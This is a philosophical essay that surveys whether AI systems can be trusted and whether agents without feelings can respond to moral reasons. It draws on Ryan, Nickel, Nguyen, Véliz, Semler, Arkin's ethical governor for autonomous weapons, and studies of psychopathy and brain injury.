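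AI could be trusted on the risk-assessment view of trust, which Ryan calls the rational account, because that view requires no particular motive. Ryan argues that this is only reliance, and gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict that he will behave, so on the rational account they trust him. Ryan thinks they plainly don't, and that the employer could disappoint them but not betray them.

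A defender of the rational account can reasonably reply that the women should worry about what their boss will do when nobody could sue him, and that his motives are evidence about that. Their reluctance to trust him may therefore also be a prediction, about situations his record doesn't cover. If so, motives matter even to someone who cares only about how he will behave.

Ryan's argument about good will is that AI feels neither satisfaction nor suffering, so its decisions do not matter to it and no one's trust can move it. Any emotion it displays is only a programmed response. Ryan's separate argument about commitment is that a trusted party must be open to blame and free to decide whether keeping a commitment is right. For example, someone asked to keep a friend's secret should tell the police if the secret is that the friend has a politician locked in his basement. Ryan denies that AI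 can be responsible for such choices.

Some writers think that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, since its designers cannot fully control it. Ryan answers that companies are responsible for the safety of their products, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. Calling the car trustworthy would help the company do that. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it does not show that a machine could never be responsible, because two parties can share responsibility, as a surgeon and a hospital do.

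The argument about good will has a different weakness, which is that Ryan wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and set aside more general systems as speculative. Today's chatbots handle a very wide range of tasks, and "programmed response" poorly describes how they produce answers. But being versatile doesn't mean they have feelings. If they have none, and if being moved by someone's trust has to be felt, Ryan's conclusion still applies to them. Jones's later wording puts the second condition in doubt.

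Ryan also says that a dog that tears up the couch can only disappoint its owner. Dogs have feelings, and many are fond of their owners, so having feelings cannot be enough to make something a proper thing to trust. Evidence that a parole machine had some faint experience would not show that people could trust it, because it might still be unable to understand that they were depending on it.

Ryan would have people speak of "reliable AI" rather than "trustworthy AI". *Keep Trusting* defends "trustworthy AI" because the phrase identifies the ethically relevant aspects of how people design and use AI. Reliability leaves some of these out. A parole machine could reliably predict arrests in a city where the police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, and it would be unfair because its predictions matched those arrests. But a critic can call the machine unfair without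 mentioning trust.

### Being angry with a car

Other philosophers think that Baier and her successors defined trust too narrowly. Nickel accepts that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that people can trust an artefact, and he tries to meet it by considering what happens when one fails. A person whose computer will not print the last chapter of a dissertation may be angry with the computer. If the person had only predicted that it would probably work, they ought to be puzzled and perhaps revise their estimate, just as someone who bets on heads should not be angry with the coin when it lands tails. Nickel concludes that people also have an attitude towards artefacts that he calls entitlement, in this case the attitude that the computer was supposed to print.

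On Nickel's account, to trust something is to be willing to stake something of value on its performance, believing that relying on it is worthwhile and that one is entitled to do so. This entitlement comes largely from the artefact's function and does not imply that the machine has a moral duty. Nickel thinks frustration is the natural response when the machine fails, whereas most writers on trust concentrate on betrayal.

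People are sometimes angry with things for no good reason, as when they kick a table they have walked into. Nickel tries to show only that people have the attitude of entitlement and that it explains their reactions, not that it is legitimate "in the deepest sense". The account gives the parole machine only limited trustworthiness. If its function is to estimate the chance of a new arrest, the board is entitled to expect a good estimate. But the low-risk prisoner who begs to stay inside has a problem outside this function, so entitlement gives the board no reason to expect the machine to detect it, whereas people expect a judge with good will to notice.

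To trust something to do a job, in Nguyen's sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. People can trust even things that nobody designed in this way, such as the ground. They normally walk without wondering whether it will hold them. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they still rely on the ground but test every step, so they no longer trust it. After another driver hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions, but could no longer stop worrying about them.

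The attitude resists ordinary doubts, though strong enough evidence can overturn it. Nguyen thinks that people need it because they cannot check everything, and that it lets them make other people and things part of how they think and act. Nguyen also uses this to explain why people speak of being betrayed by their memory, or by the ground in an earthquake. A collapsing shelf is annoying, but failed steering can feel like a betrayal because the car was working almost as part of the driver's body. To philosophers who say such talk sounds bizarre, Nguyen replies that even if it is a metaphor, something must explain why people choose this one.

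Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside those that Baier and Hawley describe, so it does not contradict them, but it gives unusual results for parole. Board members who have stopped wondering whether the scores are right trust the machine completely, whether or not it feels anything. The prisoner may trust neither the machine nor the judge, because he has good reason to question both. Nguyen doubts that people feel betrayed by a distant bureaucrat who mishandles a visa application, since they were never working closely together. For the same reason, a prisoner might not feel betrayed by a judge he met for twenty minutes, though Hawley's account would still allow him to say that she had betrayed him.

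*Hinge trust* (2025) treats trust as more basic than either good will or commitment. Drawing on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, it describes trust as a stance towards people, objects and one's own senses that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. Young children plausibly trust in this way. It is harder to see how anyone could trust a parole machine in this way, since it is a recent invention that adults can argue about and decline to use.

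Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology whom Ryan criticizes, grants that robots do not meet the usual criteria for trust between people, but thinks they can support "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" if they appear to us as social partners. On this approach, trust grows out of relationships people are already in, and they do not fully control it. They do not generally assess a stranger first and then decide to trust. A parole chatbot that remembered a prisoner's last hearing and patiently explained its recommendation might win his trust this way.

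Ryan calls this misplaced trust and warns that it can mislead people about AI's abilities. The two philosophers can both be right, because Coeckelbergh describes how trust arises and Ryan asks whether the machine merits it. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) treats these as separate questions and describes "trust without trustworthiness" between people and robots. For a prisoner, this combination could be worse than no trust at all, because he might tell a friendly chatbot things he would not have written on a form.

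### Trust in the makers

Ryan thinks that people who say they trust a machine really trust the people behind it. Users of the auction site eBay, for example, rely on its algorithms but trust the company, or the people who work there, to treat them fairly. Nguyen discusses Sanford Goldberg's similar proposal that someone who feels betrayed by a broken phone is really blaming the manufacturer. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes an indirect relationship in which engineers "stand behind" the artefacts that people rely on directly.

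However, trust in a machine's makers cannot account for everything people count on the machine to do. Nickel argues that a driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, and no Honda employee makes it fire. If people can trust something only to do what they could rely on it to do, then the driver's trust that the ignition will fire must be trust in the car. Nguyen adds that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, not about the manufacturer's intentions. The makers of a machine-learning system may not even understand how it reaches its results. Even if they are honest and careful, the system can go wrong in ways they did not expect.

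Hawley doubted that people trust groups such as companies, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, agrees that her arguments shift the burden of proof to those who disagree, and tries to meet it with an account based on commitments. If Bennett is right, people can properly trust a company even though the company itself, as distinct from its staff, presumably feels nothing. That would give some support to the idea that commitment does not require feeling. But a company makes and keeps its commitments through people who can feel, so it is a poor model for a machine that acts alone.

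A trustworthy judge commits herself to considering the prisoner's case, which even a trustworthy company would not do. The company can promise that its machine will meet a certain standard of accuracy over thousands of cases, and it can keep that promise even if the machine gets his case badly wrong. He could not then complain of a broken commitment, unless the parole board had separately promised to have someone read his file.

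### How much reliance

If Ryan is right, nobody should trust the parole machine, but the board still has to decide whether to use it. Baier remarks that "we can still rely where we no longer trust", and people sensibly rely on many things that have no good will, such as bridges. Ryan, following O'Neill, says that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgments about how reliable something is. The board would have to judge from such evidence whether the machine is reliable enough for parole, because a theory of trust cannot settle that.

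The theories do bear on how people should rely on the machine. Jones's warning about selective interpretation applies to anyone who treats it as a trusted colleague and explains away its odd results. On Nguyen's account, a parole board that investigates the machine's accuracy every year still trusts it if the board accepts each score without question in between. That could be dangerous, because an annual audit comes too late for a prisoner whose score is wrong today.

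Nguyen describes how nervous climbers learn to trust a rope by jumping off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them. The method works because the practice falls closely resemble the falls they are worried about. A parole machine can build a similar record on ordinary cases, but the prisoner who is safer in prison may resemble none of those cases. People hope that the judge's good will or commitment will carry over to such a case. That hope needs evidence too, and a prisoner who has just met her has hardly any. He may be relying mostly on the rules she has to follow and on his right to appeal, both of which could also apply to a machine's decision.

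## Whether an agent can respond to moral reasons without feeling

A low-risk prisoner who begs to stay in prison gives the parole board a reason to keep him there, and a good judge would change her decision because of it. Philosophers call this responsiveness to moral reasons, the ability to notice morally relevant facts, treat them as reasons, and act differently when the facts change. If this ability requires feeling, an unfeeling parole machine lacks it, even if its recommendations look sensible.

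### Véliz on caring

Véliz describes moral zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. Suppose one is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. In another example, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz holds that a reason has to matter to the agent, and that nothing matters to a robot without feelings, so the person's aching arms give the robot an instruction rather than a reason.

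According to this argument, an agent must know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathize with a woman in labour. The argument also draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone to act. When people consider an action, they imagine the pain or pleasure it might cause, and they flinch or smile at the thought. Véliz calls this an internal moral lab, which an unfeeling machine would lack.

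The philosopher James Moor distinguishes explicit ethical agents, which can identify ethical problems and work out solutions for themselves, from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness and free will. Véliz holds that these are really one category, so no machine will identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately unless it can feel.

Véliz accepts that we can conceive of zombies, which behave as people do but feel nothing, and denies only that they would be moral agents. A zombie would get off a woman's foot every time she asked, and would handle the strangest parole case as well as the best judge. This makes it hard to argue that a machine will act worse just because it lacks feeling. To show that real machines will fail where a zombie would succeed, Véliz needs a separate argument that nobody could build a zombie, and offers the claim that machines can only follow stand-ins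 for moral reasons.

Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. Some American for-profit colleges, whose diplomas are worth little to employers, use algorithms to find poor people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithm cannot consider whether this is right, and it cannot quit. This was true of most algorithms in 2021, but it describes present-day chatbots poorly. A user can often change a chatbot's recommendation by pointing out something it missed, and a chatbot may refuse to write an advertisement that preys on vulnerable people. Véliz could reply that the refusal comes from training and that the chatbot doesn't care about anyone, but the chatbot's behavior no longer supports the claim that it doesn't care.

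### Rodogno on the concept of wrongness

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that an agent without moral emotions cannot fully grasp what "morally wrong" means. As Semler explains it, using the concept correctly requires knowing when certain emotions are appropriate. Rodogno compares the unfeeling agent to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She can report that a tomato is red and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw about colours. But Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp why some colours make people feel calm or tired, because that depends on how the colours look.

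Semler replies that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and can study the brain processes that cause this. She might even work out for herself that red suggests anger, because fire and blood are red. Her grasp of red may be incomplete, but it seems too strict to say she lacks the concept.

Rodogno also argues that people need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness as they grow up. Semler accepts that emotions matter in human moral learning but thinks another kind of agent could learn the concept from examples or definitions. Rodogno limits the argument to present-day robots, so the two could agree about some future machine.

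Someone deciding whether to rely on a machine needs to know which moral conclusions it would miss. It might not recognize that a victim wants an apology more than money, or that a prisoner who stares at the floor is ashamed rather than bored. A machine could learn both from what people say and write about their feelings. It would have more trouble with anything people feel but seldom put into words.

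### Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on weapons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) developed two arguments against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. They wanted objections that better engineering could not remove. *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) reconstructs the first argument in three steps.

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
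2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second step has prominent supporters. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgment responds to the details of each case and does not depend on general principles. Even philosophers who believe in moral principles usually think that applying them takes judgment.

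Purves and his colleagues leave open whether moral judgment requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. They claim only that a programmed computer could have none of these. Feeling is therefore just one candidate, and someone could accept their whole argument while thinking that feeling plays no part in moral judgment.

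Philosophical Disquisitions disputes the first step. Programmers who use machine learning don't have to write down moral principles, because the machine infers patterns from many examples. Chatbots learn this way, although companies also give them written principles. Semler similarly says that codifiability is a problem about how people program machines, not about consciousness. This reply also counters Véliz's claim about stand-ins, although a pattern learned from examples can itself be a stand-in that fails in an unusual case.

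The second argument applies even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier who has sound moral judgment but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that does so 5% of the time. Purves and his colleagues see the appeal of using the machine. They object that just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, requires those who kill to do so for the right reasons.

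Purves and his colleagues imagine a man who has always wanted to murder people of a certain ethnicity. His country enters a just war against an army of those people, and he enlists and kills only legitimate targets. He follows the rules, but most people would object to sending him. They would also object to sending a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Purves and his colleagues think a machine is similar, because it lacks the attitudes needed to treat anything as a reason.

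As with Ryan's sexist employer, the racist soldier makes us uneasy partly because we predict what he will do when he can get away with it. A machine does not share his hatred. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that because real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, a weapon that cannot do so is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument of Purves and his colleagues as unsound.

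Purves and his colleagues think a machine's failure to act for the right reasons counts heavily against using it, but they do not call for an absolute ban, because a large enough moral improvement over human soldiers could outweigh that failure. By the same reasoning, a parole board could accept that its machine never acts for the right reasons and still use it because far fewer people would become victims of crime.

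### Semler's unfeeling agent

According to a standard view that Formosa and colleagues take from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and know basic moral concepts, and both abilities depend on consciousness. Semler questions this by imagining engineers who can give a robot any capacity except consciousness. If the robot could still have everything moral agency requires, moral agency does not require consciousness. Semler considers four capacities.

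The first is action. On the usual theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich partly because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler prefers the view that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action.

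But Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, and some philosophers of mind think a mental state can be about Switzerland only because of its connections with conscious experience. If these philosophers are right, nothing in the robot would count as a belief. Semler's argument relies on the most popular theories of belief, which do not require consciousness, so it will not persuade someone who rejects those theories.

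Moral agents also need moral concepts, and must be able to combine them in new ways. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Semler suggests that an agent with moral concepts must at least be able to distinguish moral rules from conventions. The hardest case is a concept such as pain, which seems to include what pain feels like. But people also apply the concept to others, whose pain they do not feel. An agent that lacked only the feeling would still know that people want pain to stop, that causing it is bad, and how pain affects their behavior. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

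An agent without feelings would have to rely on people's reports to judge how bad an experience is, for example, whether a month in solitary confinement is worse than a year without visits. A judge who has never been in prison relies on such reports too, but she can also draw on her own experience of loneliness.

The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler illustrates with a man called Aleks who is choosing a path home. The shorter path would injure a bystander. Aleks has to notice this, count it as a reason against the shorter path, and take the longer one because of it. If the bystander were not there, he would take the shorter path. Semler thinks an unfeeling agent could do all of this. It could learn that someone is in pain by being told, as people sometimes do.

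Véliz objects that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it feels the reason's pull. Semler answers that people sometimes follow their reasoning when they feel no pull, or feel one in the opposite direction. If we learned that a woman had made a series of flexible and sensible moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons. But people who share this judgment about a human being might judge a machine differently.

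Finally, a moral agent needs to understand morality. A person could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without knowing why its rules are right. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, all described without reference to feeling. They include following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

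Semler also gives examples of people who understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had. A man can understand why it matters how women are treated at work. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Véliz can reply that all these people have felt something, and that even a little experience of pain and pleasure lets them appreciate the rest. Semler asks how so little experience could be enough. A person with depression might reasonably object if someone claimed to understand depression from having once been sad.

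Perhaps a little experience teaches people that suffering matters at all, and not what each kind of suffering is like. On this view, an agent that had never felt anything might know that people avoid pain, but only in the way it knows that magnets attract iron. Semler would say that it could also know that pain is bad. The main dispute is whether anyone could know this without feeling, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

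### What would move it

An agent could have all four capacities and still not be motivated to act well. Semler replies that few philosophers believe people act only for their own pleasure. Some people do what is right because it is right, and followers of Kant think reason alone can lead them to do it. Semler infers that moral motivation could exist without feeling.

The reply shows that good feelings are not always the aim of moral action, but it leaves open whether feelings are sometimes needed to cause it. Compassion can move a woman to help a stranger even when she is not trying to make herself feel better.

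Semler's better reply relies again on the account of desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. On that account, an unfeeling agent can want other people to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. But someone who thinks that wanting involves feeling will reject the account, so the reply cannot settle the disagreement.

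Semler claims only to have moved the burden of proof, not to have proved that moral agency is possible without consciousness. Those who deny this possibility should say which capacity needs consciousness and why. Semler concedes that some theories of moral responsibility give emotions a central place and are not affected by this argument. An agent without feelings would also need something to replace the motivation that feelings give people, and Semler does not specify what.

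The argument also does not describe any existing machine. In a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that current AI systems cannot act intentionally, because they have no mental states, and that they have only minimal moral competence. Semler adds that even a true moral agent could not fill certain roles in the moral community if it lacked consciousness. Formosa and colleagues also deny that current systems are moral agents, but they allow that a future system might have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. These defenses of unfeeling agents therefore give little support for trusting today's machines with moral decisions.

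### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a much lower standard, which they call "mind-less morality". In their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which people describe it. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. It does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organizations can qualify too.

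Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on things people can observe. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if some action violates it. For example, a city might decide that a parole machine's recommendations must never depend on a prisoner's race. The machine would be good by this threshold if none of its recommendations depended on race.

The three conditions are easy to meet. Formosa and colleagues use them to define only basic agency, which they think a bacterium has. Semler regards such accounts as highly revisionary, and Véliz argues that identifying something as a moral agent already treats it as responsible for what it does. The account is still useful for checking whether a machine has done what people require. But someone has to choose the threshold in advance, and a city that considered only race when doing so would have no threshold for the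 prisoner who is safer in custody.

Machines that people can correct by criticizing them fall between this standard and Semler's. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, engineers have a reason to build them to respond appropriately to blame. Such a robot might change its conduct without feeling guilty. Véliz would deny that anyone had really held it accountable.

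### Psychopathy

Philosophers have no unfeeling moral agent to study, so they look at people who feel less than others. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves little empathy or remorse and impulsive, antisocial behavior. In *Moral appearances*, Coeckelbergh (2010) considers the worry that robots following rules without emotion would be like psychopaths. Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, since some have high IQs and can discuss moral arguments without any moral conviction.

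The best-known experiment uses a task that psychologists first devised for children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that even three-year-olds say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting someone would be wrong whatever the teacher said. James Blair (1995) gave a version of the task to 20 offenders in British secure psychiatric hospitals, 10 of whom scored high on a standard psychopathy checklist. These 10 did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of wrong, and were less likely than the others to mention harm to the victim when explaining their answers.

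Blair proposed that psychopaths never learn what is special about harming people because they do not respond normally to others' distress. If that is right, they should treat hitting like talking in class, as acceptable with permission. Instead, they treated talking in class like hitting, and said it would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to show the staff that treatment had worked. If so, their answers reflect their hope of being released more than their understanding of right and wrong.

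Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) asked 109 prisoners to identify which acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. They told the prisoners in advance that half the acts were of this kind, so calling everything wrong would no longer look good. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

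Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) instead gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups thought it less permissible to harm someone through direct physical contact than from a distance, even when the harm would save more people, and the psychopaths' overall pattern of answers was like everyone else's. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The experiment tested only whether they know right from wrong, and with 14 psychopaths it could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

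*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* provides some evidence that moral motivation can differ from moral judgment. In the study, 102 students said whether certain acts would be acceptable and whether they would do them. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, more often said they would harm one person to help several, but they did not judge it more acceptable. However, these were students imagining what they would do.

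More sensitive methods do find differences in judgment. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews experiments that separately measure how much people's answers depend on consequences, on moral norms, and on a general preference for doing nothing. In these experiments, people high in psychopathy consistently gave less weight to norms, both when judging actions and when choosing them. Some studies also found that they gave less weight to consequences, but others did not.

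The evidence most favourable to Véliz concerns fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy was more closely related to judgments about frightening people than to judgments about physically harming them. People's predictions of how a frightening remark would make them feel statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathy and finding such remarks acceptable. This fits the idea that people use their own feelings to judge what they may do to others, but the effect was only just statistically significant.

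Psychopaths clearly behave badly, but this is partly true by definition, because clinicians use antisocial behavior to diagnose the disorder. Missing emotion is also not the only possible cause. Semler points out that psychopaths have trouble governing themselves rationally in many ways. They also have some feelings. Véliz replies that feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and notes that callousness tends to go with a higher tolerance for pain. That correlation fits the view that moral agency requires feeling, though impulsiveness and poor judgment could still explain much of what psychopaths do.

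### Damage to the frontal lobes

Brain injuries let researchers compare a person's behaviour before and after the damage. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient called Elliot, a successful man in his thirties who had surgery to remove a brain tumour and damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. He remained highly intelligent, but he lost his job, put his savings into a disastrous business and went through two divorces. He could recount all this without distress. In the laboratory he did well on tests of moral reasoning and social problem-solving, but after listing sensible solutions to a problem, he said he still would not know what to do.

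Elliot's judgment seemed intact in tests even as his conduct deteriorated, but he was mostly imprudent rather than cruel. Damasio proposed that bodily reactions learned from experience normally steer people away from bad options. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) tested this with a card game in which two of the four decks paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Ten healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from the bad decks, and started avoiding those decks before they could explain why. Six patients with frontal-lobe damage showed no such reaction, and even those who worked out which decks were bad kept choosing from them.

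Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) offered a different explanation. The bad decks began with large wins, so players had to unlearn a first impression. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with similar damage played as well as healthy people. The original patients may have done badly because they were slow to change a learned preference, not simply because they lacked emotional warnings.

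Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) compared the moral judgments of 6 people who had damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes with those of 12 people who had other brain injuries and 12 healthy people. All of them answered 50 questions, including one about smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding and killing a whole group. The 6 patients were much more willing than the others to approve direct harm that would save more people. Their answers did not differ on questions where the harm was indirect or on questions unrelated to morality, and they rejected plainly selfish harms, as everyone else did.

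Koenigs and colleagues took this as evidence that emotion contributes to certain moral judgments. The patients had weaker feelings of guilt, shame and empathy, so loss of feeling is a plausible cause. It is less clear that their judgments were mistaken, because a utilitarian philosopher would give many of the same answers. The patients also still had some emotions. In another study that year, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that people with this kind of damage rejected more unfair offers of money than others did, apparently out of anger.

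Injuries in early childhood have worse effects. Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues (1999) described two adults whose frontal lobes had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Both grew up to lie and steal, and showed little guilt. Unlike Elliot, they reasoned about moral problems as young children do, mainly by considering whether they would be punished. This suggests that Elliot could still pass tests of moral reasoning because he had learned morality before his operation. It also supports Rodogno's view that emotions help people acquire moral concepts. But the study described only two patients, and such early damage could also have disrupted other kinds of learning.

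### Autism and empathy

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people. She relied mainly on published clinical descriptions and autistic people's own accounts, and did no experiment. Autistic people often have difficulty working out what others think and feel, but many are conscientious and care a great deal about treating others fairly. Kennett therefore argued that psychopaths lack not empathy but a concern to act on reasons, a view closer to Kant's account of morality than to Hume's.

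If Kennett is right, people who seriously lack empathy can still make moral judgments, be motivated by them and act well. But the argument depends on what empathy is. Semler describes Elisa Aaltola's reply, which distinguishes knowing what another person feels from sharing the feeling. In Aaltola's account, autistic people have trouble knowing what others feel but readily share their feelings, while the reverse is true of psychopaths. If so, autistic people's good conduct would be evidence that shared feeling is important.

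Semler is not persuaded that an agent needs feeling to respond to moral reasons. Psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or their moral agency may suffer because they reason poorly about their own lives. But autism cannot show that morality is possible without any feeling, because an autistic person who is upset by an unfair rule is moved by a feeling, even if it is not empathy. In 2008 the philosopher Victoria McGeer similarly suggested that autistic people's moral concern may come from a strong emotional need for order.

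### From human minds to machines

All these people have human minds in which some part works differently or has stopped working, and the rest of a human mind develops alongside feelings. When the power steering in a modern car fails, the car becomes harder to steer than an old car that never had it. Similarly, Elliot may have had trouble with decisions because other parts of his brain had come to depend on signals that no longer arrived. If so, his case tells us little about a machine designed to work without those signals.

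The experiments also cannot separate felt experience from the processes that usually accompany it. Frontal-lobe damage disrupts brain activity that marks some options as bad. The healthy card players avoided the bad decks early, which suggests that this activity may influence choices partly outside awareness. If so, a machine might have a process that served the same function without feeling anything. The studies of psychopathy have the same limitation, because someone who feels little fear also processes threats differently.

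The evidence doesn't show that machines can respond to moral reasons without feeling, either. The psychopaths in Cima's study may have judged the dilemmas normally because they had some feelings, or because they grew up among people who constantly told them what was wrong. Language models have also learned from the writing of people who feel, and might pick up much of the same moral knowledge, though only tests of the models could show how much.

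A lack of remorse makes a psychopath more dangerous because he still wants money, status and excitement. A parole machine that felt nothing might have no comparable desires, or training might have given it aims that nobody intended, and studies of people cannot show which is true.

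## The case that machines may act better because they do not feel

If a machine has no desires that tempt it to do wrong, its lack of feeling might be an advantage. People make some of their worst decisions when they are frightened, angry or humiliated. A parole judge whose sister has just been burgled may be too hard on burglars that month, and a machine would not have that personal reason to be harsh. The best-known version of this argument is about soldiers.

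### Arkin's robots

Ronald Arkin is a roboticist whose research was partly funded by the US Army Research Office. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he says he is convinced that robots can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. He gives six reasons for this view.

Three of Arkin's reasons concern what happens to people under stress. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed risks his life by waiting, so he has a motive to shoot first. A robot does not need to protect itself, and its commander can sacrifice it. Designers can also build it without anger or frustration. And it need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. Arkin mentions the American warship Vincennes, where this may have contributed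 to the crew's shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The other three reasons have little to do with feeling. Robots could have better sensors, combine information from more sources before firing, and report violations by the soldiers they work with. A robot that felt fear could do all of this too, so if robots do behave better than soldiers, their lack of feeling may explain only part of the difference.

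A robot can protect itself without feeling fear. A robot vacuum cleaner backs away from stairs, presumably without being afraid of them. Arkin's first reason therefore depends on what engineers design the robot to protect, and an unfeeling robot ordered to preserve itself above all else might also shoot first.

### What soldiers reported

Much of Arkin's evidence about human soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. 55% of soldiers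 and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. But violations were also more common among soldiers who had seen heavy combat or lost a team member. Soldiers who see the worst fighting probably have more to be angry about and more opportunities to mistreat people, so the figures do not show how much of the mistreatment anger caused.

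Some of the problems were not emotional. Despite their training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Arkin's list of possible explanations for war crimes includes revenge and frustration, but also unclear orders, inexperienced troops and weak leadership. An army could address the last three without using robots.

Arkin also worries about soldiers who feel too little. People who kill from a great distance can pretend that they are not killing human beings, and so feel no regret. He thinks this is a bad sign for efforts to reduce atrocities. If he is right, feeling must be restraining some of the soldiers who fight at close range. He could answer that a soldier at a distance may still hate the enemy and has lost only the feelings that would hold him back, while a robot has neither the hatred nor those feelings. That seems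 a fair answer, but the robot then needs something else to hold it back.

### The ethical governor

Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. In outline, it blocks any attack that the laws of war forbid or that the robot's orders do not require. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe a second component, the "ethical adaptor", which examines the results of the robot's actions and can only make the constraints stricter.

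Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam based the adaptor on moral emotions. A number that represents guilt rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. Arkin thus wants the robot to have some of the effects of guilt, though he does not expect it to feel any.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would probably call this design a safety feature, like the guard on a lawnmower, since they deny that ethics is only about preventing harm. Arkin called the design very preliminary and listed "daunting problems", such as turning treaties into rules that a computer can apply and telling fighters from civilians. The second is especially serious because the governor depends on what the rest of the robot detects. If the robot mistakes a shepherd's stick for a rifle, the governor's rules may allow it to shoot him.

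### Kant's holy will

The idea of an agent that does right because nothing tempts it to do wrong is much older than robots. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a "holy will", such as God's, which necessarily wills what is right. Humans experience morality as commands because they often want to do something else. A holy will has no such desires, so Kant says the word "ought" does not apply to it.

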